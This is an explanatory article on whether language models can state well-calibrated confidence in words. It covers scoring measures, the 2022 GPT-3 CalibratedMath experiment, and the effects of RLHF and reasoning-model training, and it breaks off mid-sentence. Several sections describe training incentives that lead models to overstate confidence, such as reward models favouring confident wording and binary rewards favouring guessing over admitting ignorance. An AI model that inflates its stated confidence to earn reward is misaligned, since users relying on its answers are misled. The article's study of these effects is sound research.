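# Verbalized calibration: can language models express well-calibrated uncertainty in words?

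## What it means for a model to state calibrated confidence

A user asks a language model what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1869. Asked how sure it is, the model replies "80%". Researchers call this verbalized confidence, which a model states in its output as a number or as a phrase such as "fairly sure". The figure is useful only if about 80% of the answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right. This match between stated confidence and the share of right answers is called calibration.

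In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its own answers, and much of the later vocabulary comes from their paper. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), found 53 relevant papers since 2022.

### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Pre-training adjusts the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. A reward model is a separate network trained on human preferences between answers to give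 any answer a score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

We can look for a model's confidence in three places. Lin and colleagues illustrate them with the question "What is 952 − 55?", which GPT-3 answers with 897.

- **Answer probability** is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of "897". Researchers read it from the logits, or estimate it by asking the question many times and counting how often the answer comes back. It needs no extra training.
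- **The indirect logit** takes a second step. The researcher appends "True/false:" to the finished answer and reads off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the same kind of quantity P(True).
- **Verbalized confidence** is whatever the model writes after the word "Confidence:", for instance "61%" or "Medium". It works for any system that outputs text, including one whose probabilities nobody outside the developer can see.

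The model generates the "61%" token by token, like the rest of its text. Nothing in this process forces the number to match the answer probability or P(True). If it does match, that is because of training or prompting.

Phrases are harder to score than numbers because their meaning varies more from person to person. Studies reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues found that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. A researcher therefore has to assign a phrase a probability or range before scoring it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), for example, assigns 55 to 70% to "likely" and 80 to 90% to "very likely".

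### Why answer probability can mislead

One reason to ask a model for its confidence in words is that the probabilities it already computes are for strings of tokens, and one claim can be worded in many ways. "1869", "In 1869" and "The canal opened in 1869" all make the same claim about the canal, but they share a total probability of 1 with every other possible answer.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give an example in which a model asked for the capital of France assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the first two strings mean the same thing, so the model assigns 0.9 to the claim that the capital is Paris. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", the three string probabilities stay the same, but the probability of that claim falls to 0.5 and the model is uncertain about the answer itself.

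Length makes this worse, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. A sentence of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.35. Rare wording also lowers a string's probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 assigns a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but a lower one to "U.S. of A." than to "Canada".

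Two methods partly correct for probability being split among paraphrases. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers, use a smaller language model to group those that imply each other, and add up the probabilities within each group. Kadavath and colleagues list the options in the prompt and let the model pick a letter, so each option is a single token and probability is no longer split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". But the second method requires a list of options, and Lin and colleagues point out that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to collect. They also use questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". A model could be certain that 7 is prime and still give "7" a low probability because it also assigns probability to other primes. Adding up paraphrases does not help here, since 7 and 11 are different answers.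 P(True) and verbalized confidence avoid the problem because both concern a single answer that has already been given.

### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

No finite test can check this at every p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare, within each group k, the average confidence (conf) with the share of right answers (acc). The calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers nₖ out of N:

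calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Guo and colleagues use groups of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and call the result expected calibration error (ECE). Lin and colleagues use groups with equal numbers of answers and call the result mean absolute deviation (MAD).

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

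Brier score = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures. Discrimination is a separate property, defined as how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

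Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on five answers (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| B | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |

For Model A, the 80% group contributes 4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² = 0.8 to the Brier sum, and the 60% group contributes 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.2. The total is 2.0 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.20. Model C is overconfident by 25 points, and both measures reflect this.

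Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but Model A is more useful. A user who can check only five answers would check the ones Model A gave 60% confidence and find two of the three mistakes. Model B's confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so checking five would find one and a half mistakes on average. A model can be perfectly calibrated by stating its overall success rate for every answer, but this doesn't help the user tell which answers to trust more.

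Brier (1950), writing about weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. His example has the same numbers as Model B, with a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, three of which are rainy. His score is 0.42, twice Model B's 0.21, because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", while current practice counts only one of them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make a similar point about forecasts from long-run climate averages, which are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they stay too close to the average to be informative about a particular day.

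Model A does have the best Brier score, though only by 0.01. The margin is small because each score includes 0.21 from the mix of right and wrong answers (0.7 × 0.3), which is the same for all three models. Model A's score is 0.01 below that because its two groups each differ from the 70% average by 10 points, and 0.1² = 0.01. Model C's overconfidence adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to its score. A Brier score therefore means little without the model's accuracy beside it, and comparing the scores of models with different accuracies mixes accuracy with the quality of their confidence.

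One weakness of calibration error is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on five answers and gets four right, then states 80% on five others and gets three right. It is more confident on the set where it is less accurate. Grouping the answers by stated confidence gives a calibration error of 0.2. But when all ten answers are in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the error is zero.

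### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not beat by "playing the system", that is, by writing down something other than the forecast he believed. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery, a rule is proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. (They treat scores as rewards to maximise; the Brier score is a penalty, so the best value is the lowest.)

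The proof for the Brier score is short. Let p be the true probability that an answer is right and q the stated one. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Once the model has given its answer, it can't change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so overstating confidence adds the same penalty as understating it by the same amount.

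Rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. Suppose a developer penalised the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Training on that penalty would push every confidence above one half up to certainty. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule either, as Lin and colleagues note. A model with the information to answer like Model A would have no worse a calibration error if it answered like Model B.

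Pre-training already uses a strictly proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which is best in expectation when the predicted distribution equals the true one. But it scores predictions of the next token in a text. If people often write a falsehood, the correct probability of it appearing in text may be high.

### Accuracy, calibration and faithfulness

The user with the Suez question might want three different things from the model: a correct date, a percentage that fits the model's record, or a percentage that reflects how settled the answer is inside the model. The last of these is faithful confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned it into a measure. They put the question to the model again, twenty times in their experiments, and take as internal confidence the share of new answers that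 do not contradict the original one. They then estimate how decisive the original wording is, defined as the probability a reader would give the claim on the strength of the response alone. For a response with n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1 / n) · Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If twelve of the twenty new answers give 1869 and eight give another year, internal confidence is 0.6. The unhedged answer "The canal opened in 1869" has a decisiveness near 1, so it scores about 0.6 for faithfulness. "I'm about 60% sure it was 1869" scores close to 1. These scores don't depend on when the canal actually opened.

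A model can have one of the three properties and lack another. A model that gets 20 answers in 100 right and states 20% each time is calibrated but mostly wrong. One that gets 95 right and states 60% each time is accurate but badly calibrated. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it in all twenty samples and state 100%, which is faithful but wrong. Model B is calibrated but unfaithful if its answers stay fixed on some questions and vary on others, because its constant 70% hides the difference. For this reason, *MetaFaith* (2025) scores the match between wording and internal confidence separately from the match between internal confidence and accuracy.

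A proper scoring rule does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose that when asked any question of a certain type, a model gives the same answer in every sample, but it is right on only 60% of those questions. Stating 60% confidence gives the best Brier score, while the faithful statement is 100% because the samples all agree. The 60% figure is more useful to a user deciding whether to trust the answer, but less useful to someone who wants to know what is going on inside the model.

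### Calibration and honesty

That second interest is why work on calibration so often mentions honesty. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can express in natural language everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of its internal states. They cite *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which defines honesty more narrowly, as never asserting what the system does not believe. A silent system would meet that definition, but Lin and colleagues also require that the model be able to communicate what it represents.

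Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty from two neighbouring properties. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and undeluded if what it believes is true. An honest system states what it believes, so it is truthful if it is also undeluded, but it will state falsehoods if its beliefs are false. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because there is no agreed way to establish what a model believes, and partly because a system rewarded for a false statement could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. They list calibration among the properties a broadly truthful system should have. Kadavath and colleagues instead use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes calibration, so a claim that a method makes models "more honest" can mean different things.

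A model can be calibrated without being honest under Lin and colleagues' definition. They give the example of a model that imitates a well-calibrated person, so that its percentages match the outcomes but express that person's uncertainty rather than its own. Imitation works only if the same questions are hard for both, which is one reason they chose arithmetic, where GPT-3's abilities differ greatly from a human's. A model could also learn how often it answers each type of question correctly and state that rate, without using anything it represents about the specific answer.

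## The 2022 experiment: GPT-3 learns to state its confidence

In 2020, before Lin and colleagues' experiment, the writer Gwern Branwen got GPT-3 to put its confidence into words without training it. He gave it simple trivia questions, with a prompt that contained instructions and a few solved examples, and GPT-3 rated its answers with phrases such as "highly likely" or "remote". The test questions were of the same kind as the examples, so the trial did not show whether GPT-3 could judge its answers to other kinds of questions.

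Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Conversational Agents’ Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, used training to match a chatbot's tone to its accuracy. The chatbot, BlenderBot, got only 4.8% of trivia questions right. It answered 29% of the questions in a confident tone, and only 14% of those confident answers were right. Mielke and colleagues trained a separate predictor to estimate, from the chatbot's internal representations, how likely an answer was to be right. A fine-tuned version of the chatbot then reworded the answer to sound as sure as that estimate warranted. The chatbot's tone then matched its accuracy much better, but the estimate came from the predictor, not from the chatbot itself.

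Lin, Hilton and Evans had GPT-3 write its own confidence in its answers and tested it on types of questions that were not in its training. In the abstract they posted on 28 May 2022, they wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They left that claim out of the abstract of the journal version, also published in 2022.

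### Why arithmetic

GPT-3 can't appear calibrated on arithmetic just by copying how confident people sound, because it and people tend to get different questions wrong. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions such as "What is 2 × 3 × 7?", so copying human confidence would make it state far too much confidence in its multiplication answers.

Lin and colleagues published their questions and code under the name CalibratedMath. A program generates the questions, which come in 21 types.

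| Group | Types | Examples | Use in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 7 | "What is 109 - 3?"; rounding; number sequences | Training |
| Multiplication and division | 8 | "What is 8 * 64?"; remainders; percentages | Test |
| Several right answers | 6 | "Name any prime number smaller than 100?" | Test |

Most types are divided into sub-tasks by how many digits the numbers have and how they are written ("1000" or "1,000"). Plain addition has 24 sub-tasks, and the whole training group has 109. Some sub-tasks are predictably harder for GPT-3 than others, so a model that states the same confidence on every sub-task will often be wrong about its chance of answering correctly.

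The model was the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Smaller models got so many questions wrong that they would have been reasonably well calibrated if they had stated 0% every time.

### How GPT-3 learned to state a percentage

Fine-tuning needs examples of answers paired with a suitable confidence, but whether a single answer is right or wrong doesn't show how confident the model should have been. Lin and colleagues therefore based the confidence on GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions. They drew 100 random questions from each sub-task in the training group, about 10,000 in all, and collected GPT-3's answers. They labeled every answer in a sub-task with the share of that sub-task's answers that were right. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the questions, its own answers and these labels. They left the answers unchanged because they wanted to improve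 GPT-3's confidence, not its arithmetic.

Each answer's label is the percentage of questions in its sub-task that GPT-3 got right, so right and wrong answers from the same sub-task have the same label. For 952 − 55, GPT-3's right answer of 897 has the label 61%. GPT-3 wrongly answered "What is 6 + 5 + 7?" with 17, and the label is 36% because it got 36% of such sums right.

The method's main weakness is that the label for an easy question can reflect GPT-3's performance on harder questions of the same type. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which might get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

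The same weakness affects how long training should last. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, so both answers have the label 50%. A model that states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one has a perfect Brier score, but further training on the labels would pull both figures towards 50%. Lin and colleagues therefore tracked the Brier score on the training questions as well as the fit to the labels. They stopped after about 2,700 examples, when the fit was still improving but the Brier score was not. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but fine-tuning on labels was easier with OpenAI's interface.

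### A win on one test and a loss on the other

GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the questions with several right answers. To stay calibrated on the easier questions, the model had to be much more confident than it had usually been in training. It also had to judge answers about concepts the training questions never mentioned, such as prime numbers and perfect squares. The multiplication and division questions introduced new operations too. They were harder than the training questions, but the difference in difficulty was smaller.

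Lin and colleagues compared the stated percentages with answer probability, the indirect logit and a constant guess. For the indirect logit, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same questions to predict "True" or "False" for each answer, so these labels distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The constant guess used the same figure for every question, chosen for the best Brier score on the training questions. Lower scores are better in every column.

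| Method | Several right answers: Brier score | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Indirect logit | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant guess | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

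Stated confidence was clearly the best method on the questions with several right answers. But on multiplication and division, its calibration error was more than twice that of the constant guess, and its Brier score was about the same. These results fit the abstract's description of the model as "moderately calibrated" when the questions change.

The constant guess can also show whether GPT-3's stated percentages carried any information about particular answers. The guess's calibration error is the gap between it and GPT-3's actual accuracy on the test. Subtracting the square of that gap from the guess's Brier score gives the score of a forecaster who states the correct average for every answer. That score is 0.341 − 0.311² ≈ 0.244 for questions with several right answers, and 0.153 − 0.085² ≈ 0.146 for multiplication and division. GPT-3's stated percentages scored better than this forecaster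 on the first test (0.220) but worse on the second (0.155), where answer probability and the indirect logit both scored better. On multiplication and division, a user would therefore have been slightly better off with the correct average than with GPT-3's individual percentages.

The stated numbers beat answer probability by a wide margin on the first test, partly because of the choice of questions. When a question has many right answers, answer probability can be low even for one that is certainly right. The indirect logit doesn't have this problem, but it was also very underconfident. Lin and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, meaning it adapted too closely to the training questions, because its true/false labels offered no comparable signal for when to stop training. The stated numbers were underconfident too, but less so.

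### Confidence in words, or in codes

In a second version, GPT-3 stated one of five confidence levels instead of a percentage. Each level covered a 20-point range and counted as the midpoint of that range, from 10% to 90%. Lin and colleagues first tried the words "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". Then they tried arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom"), which worked very slightly better, and they used the names from then on.

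This makes "in words" a weaker claim than it sounds. GPT-3 learned which of five tokens to write after which answers, and the researchers converted the tokens into probabilities, so the method did not depend on the meaning of a word like "high". A user who read "Confidence: dan" would have to be told which probability "dan" stood for.

Users at least know what percentages mean, but GPT-3 may have treated them as codes too. The fine-tuned model seemed to write a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in training. If it had learned a general link between numbers and chances of being right, we would expect it to use figures that were missing from its training data as well.

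Lin and colleagues write that the two versions perform similarly, but their scores differ quite a lot. On questions with several right answers, the five levels had a Brier score of 0.290, much worse than the percentages' 0.220. On multiplication and division, the five levels did better, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.155 and a calibration error of 0.106 against 0.190.

The limited set of percentages in the training data mattered more when Lin and colleagues reversed the training, fine-tuning GPT-3 on multiplication and division and testing it on the other two groups. GPT-3 is so bad at multiplication and division that labels above 50% are rare, but most of the tasks with several right answers require them. On those tasks, the Brier score of the stated percentages rose to 0.363. This was still better than answer probability (0.374), the constant guess (0.401) and the indirect logit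 (0.439), and Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence again generalises reasonably well. That conclusion is generous, because the stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.407, worse than the 0.337 of answer probability. They were off by about 40 points on average, too much to be of much use. The five levels did better, with a Brier score of 0.305 and a calibration error of 0.302.

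The reversed model did much better on addition and subtraction, where the right level of confidence was closer to that in its training data. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.099, compared with 0.143 for answer probability and 0.150 for the indirect logit, but a constant guess had a lower error than all three, at 0.085.

### What GPT-3 had learned

Training could have improved GPT-3's stated confidence in several ways, only some of which involve the model judging its own answers. Lin and colleagues tested three explanations.

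The simplest explanation is that GPT-3 learned to report its answer probability. If so, its stated confidence should have failed where answer probability failed, but stated confidence did far better on the questions with several right answers. Lin and colleagues also compared the two methods' Brier scores on each multiplication and division sub-task and found only a moderate correlation. These results are good evidence against plain copying, but they do not rule out that GPT-3 used answer probability along with other information.

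GPT-3 might instead have learned simple cues, such as "large numbers mean low confidence". To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format as inputs. They compared it with the version of GPT-3 that states its confidence on five levels rather than as a percentage. The last row of the table relates to the third explanation.

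| Method | Several right answers: Brier score | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, five levels | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Simple cues | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Linear probe | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

When GPT-3 stated its confidence in levels, it beat the cues on every measure, but its Brier score on questions with several right answers was only 0.007 better. When it used percentages, its lead on those questions grew to 0.077, but its calibration error on multiplication and division (0.190) was slightly worse than that of the cues. So neither version beat the cues convincingly on both tests.

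The regression was also at a disadvantage because it was trained only on addition and subtraction, so it had no data on how difficult multiplication or prime numbers are for GPT-3. GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic and could have learned from it that multiplication is harder. That would still be a rule about types of question, just a better one than the regression could learn. In slides for a talk on the paper, Lin and colleagues answer the question of whether GPT-3 relies on simple cues with "Not for heuristics we tested", and the result supports little more than that.

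Lin and colleagues favour the explanation that GPT-3 already represented something about the reliability of its answers before fine-tuning, and that the training taught it to express this. One piece of evidence comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. They took the embedding of each question with GPT-3's answer and trained a linear probe, a classifier that is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether the answer was right. The probe worked fairly well on multiplication and division, where it beat the simple cues, but on questions with several right answers its Brier score was worse than that of the cues. The embeddings also came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to compare the meanings of texts, though Lin and colleagues expect that the original would give similar results. And a probe can show that information is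 present in a model without showing that the model uses it when it writes "61%".

The other piece of evidence is that GPT-3 needed only about 50 examples to become fairly well calibrated. Lin and colleagues put between 1 and 50 labelled examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, and drew new ones for every question because GPT-3 tended to copy the last example of a fixed set. With only a few examples, its confidence was visibly uncalibrated. It began to improve at about 25, and at 50 it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model, which was trained on more than 2,500. Fifty examples cover fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks and none of the test questions, so GPT-3 probably didn't learn from them what makes a question difficult. More likely, it already had that information and learned from the examples how to use it. The scoring helped a little, because Lin and colleagues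 took a weighted average of the five most likely tokens instead of the single percentage GPT-3 would have written.

This second result is stronger, but it doesn't show what the information was about. GPT-3 may have represented how likely this answer was to be right, or only how hard this type of question is. The labels can't distinguish these possibilities, because they are the same for right and wrong answers within a sub-task. A sharper test would compare GPT-3's stated confidence in right and wrong answers within one sub-task. If it stated higher confidence for 897 than for a wrong answer to an equally hard subtraction, it would be using something about the answer itself. In their slides, Lin and colleagues answer "Maybe" to the question of whether the fine-tuned model uses features from pre-training.

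### The argument from calibration to honesty

Lin and colleagues wanted GPT-3's confidence estimates to be honest as well as useful, because an honest model with a mistaken or malign internal state could report that state, and people could then act on it. They argue that if GPT-3 is well calibrated on diverse questions after this kind of fine-tuning, it probably isn't misrepresenting its confidence. To be calibrated on many kinds of question, a model needs information about where it goes wrong. It can't learn this by imitating people, because they make different mistakes, so the information probably comes from the model's own internal state. The slides describe the result only as "evidence the estimates are honest".

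The argument is reasonable, but the experiment only partly meets its condition, because all the questions were arithmetic and calibration on the new types was moderate at best. The training labels are also a problem, because they were GPT-3's average success rates on each sub-task. Suppose GPT-3 answers 100 every time someone asks for 10 × 10, and nothing inside the model points to another answer. If its success rate on two-digit multiplication is 20%, a label of 20% would train it to report doubt that it doesn't have. That label would be perfectly calibrated over the whole sub-task but would misrepresent the model's internal state on this question. Calibration on diverse questions would be better evidence of honesty if the training had not supplied the average success rates.

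Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their test was narrow. They write that GPT-3's accuracy differed a lot between training and test, but the content and format of the questions changed little. They suggested trying other subjects, such as history and biology; other formats, such as chat, long answers and forecasting; models with a better grasp of probability; and reinforcement learning. The slides also suggest testing decisions, since a model could act on its uncertainty as well as report it. Narrow training remains a concern. Tests in 2026 found that when models learn to track their accuracy, the skill doesn't extend far beyond questions like those used in training.

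## Chat and reasoning models: how training rewards changed stated confidence

Lin and colleagues had to train GPT-3 to state its confidence. Later chat models give a percentage when asked, but their developers had trained them on human preferences, which changed both their answer probabilities and their stated confidence.

### What RLHF did to answer probability

Before RLHF, answer probabilities were fairly well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities matched accuracy more closely in larger models and when the prompt contained solved examples. After RLHF, they found that the probabilities looked "very miscalibrated". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same change: GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions tracked its accuracy closely before RLHF and much less closely afterward.

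Pre-training favours probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, but in reinforcement learning a model earns the most reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to one date and 0.4 to another, and on questions like this its preferred date is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores the first date even slightly higher, moving probability from the second date to the first raises the average reward. This holds however high the first date's probability already is, so training can push it towards 1 while accuracy stays at 60%. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

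Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the miscalibration from RLHF by dividing the logits by a "temperature" of 2.5 before applying softmax, which pulls the probabilities closer together. With two options, it turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. The same temperature worked on several sets of questions, so RLHF seems mostly to have exaggerated the differences between answers rather than erased them. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) later predicted a separate temperature for each token, because the effect of RLHF varies. This improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier corrections on three benchmarks.

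Both corrections need the logits, which the companies behind the most popular chat models often did not provide.

### Asking chat models for a percentage

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether users could get calibrated confidence from chat models by asking for it. They tested five models, without further fine-tuning, on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. To estimate answer probability without logits, they asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They used another language model to identify replies that meant the same thing.

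In the simplest version, the model gave an answer and a percentage in one reply. In another, it listed four guesses and a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the calibration errors.

| Model | TriviaQA: answer probability | TriviaQA: stated | SciQ: answer probability | SciQ: stated | SciQ: stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
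| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On TriviaQA, stated confidence had lower error than answer probabilities in all five models. On SciQ, it was only slightly better for the GPT models, and it was worse for both Claude models when they gave a single guess. When the Claude models listed two guesses, their stated confidence had the lower error. Tian and colleagues took the idea of listing guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's error fell from 0.445 to 0.350, so its percentages were still about 35 points off on average.

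Calibration also depended on how the researchers asked for confidence. When GPT-3.5 answered first and gave its percentage in a second turn, its error rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. On SciQ, that error was higher than the error from using answer probability. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not fix this. Phrases worked about as well as numbers. GPT-3.5 chose from a list of expressions such as "likely", and the researchers converted these to numbers using a survey of 123 people. The resulting error was 0.062 on TriviaQA and 0.166 on SciQ.

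Better calibration did not usually mean better discrimination. Tian and colleagues measured discrimination by progressively dropping the least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. For GPT-3.5, using stated confidence instead of answer probability changed this score from 0.869 to 0.879 on TriviaQA and from 0.752 to 0.744 on SciQ. The stated percentages were closer to the right level on average, but no more useful for identifying wrong answers. TruthfulQA was an exception, with GPT-4's score rising from 0.462 to 0.622. Llama 2's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.865 to 0.793, even though its calibration error halved. The score also rises with accuracy, so part of that drop may come from comparing the most common of ten answers with a single answer.

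### Why chat models sound too sure

Answer probabilities after RLHF are a low bar for calibration, and the chat models' stated percentages were still often too high. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in the reward model. They added a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to an identical copy. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the original preference data had marked that answer as the worse of two. A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its score by stating more confidence, whether or not its answer is good.

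Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached, so that it gives a higher score to high confidence on preferred answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (between 0 and 1), scores the bare answer as r, and compares r with a running average r̄ of past scores:

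adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

If an answer scores 0.5 above the average, stating 90% adds 0.4 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.4. For an answer 0.5 below the average, the reverse holds. This adjustment removes the blanket bonus for confidence, but it is not a proper scoring rule because it is linear in the stated confidence s. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% when it can expect an answer to score above average and 0% when it can expect a below-average score, so it has no incentive to state an intermediate confidence such as 60%.

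Both repairs train on preferences and don't need correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a calibration error of 0.208 before RLHF and 0.173 after ordinary RLHF. The retrained reward model reduced it to 0.121, and the adjusted reward reduced it to 0.046. The repairs mainly lowered average confidence and didn't improve discrimination. AUROC was 0.59 before RLHF, and 0.56 and 0.58 with the repairs.

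These figures also weaken the paper's claim that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration. When the Llama model answered without written reasoning, its calibration error fell after RLHF on four of the six question sets. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because more answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the error rose on five of the six sets, but by less than 0.02 on each. The evidence that reward models favour high confidence is stronger than the evidence that RLHF always increases calibration error.

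In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias against hedging in ordinary language. They used an open-source reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. But readers treat plain statements as confident too. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain and emphatically confident replies about equally often, nearly 90% of the time.

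Zhou and colleagues then examined four datasets used to train the reward model, in which one text of each pair is marked as better. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The data therefore show a small bias against hedging and no preference for emphatic confidence. The hedges may not be why people rejected those texts, since hedged answers may also have been vaguer or more often wrong. Some of the preferences may not have come from people, as one dataset has "Synthetic" in its name. Leng and colleagues' test is better evidence about cause, because the two copies it compared differed only in confidence.

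### Rewarding only the right answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training avoids a reward model's bias towards high confidence because it doesn't use a reward model, but stated confidence has no effect on the reward. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.60 whether it states 60% or 100%. It also receives 0 for admitting that it doesn't know, so guessing always gives at least as high an average reward.

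Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to this reward. If q is the stated confidence and 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

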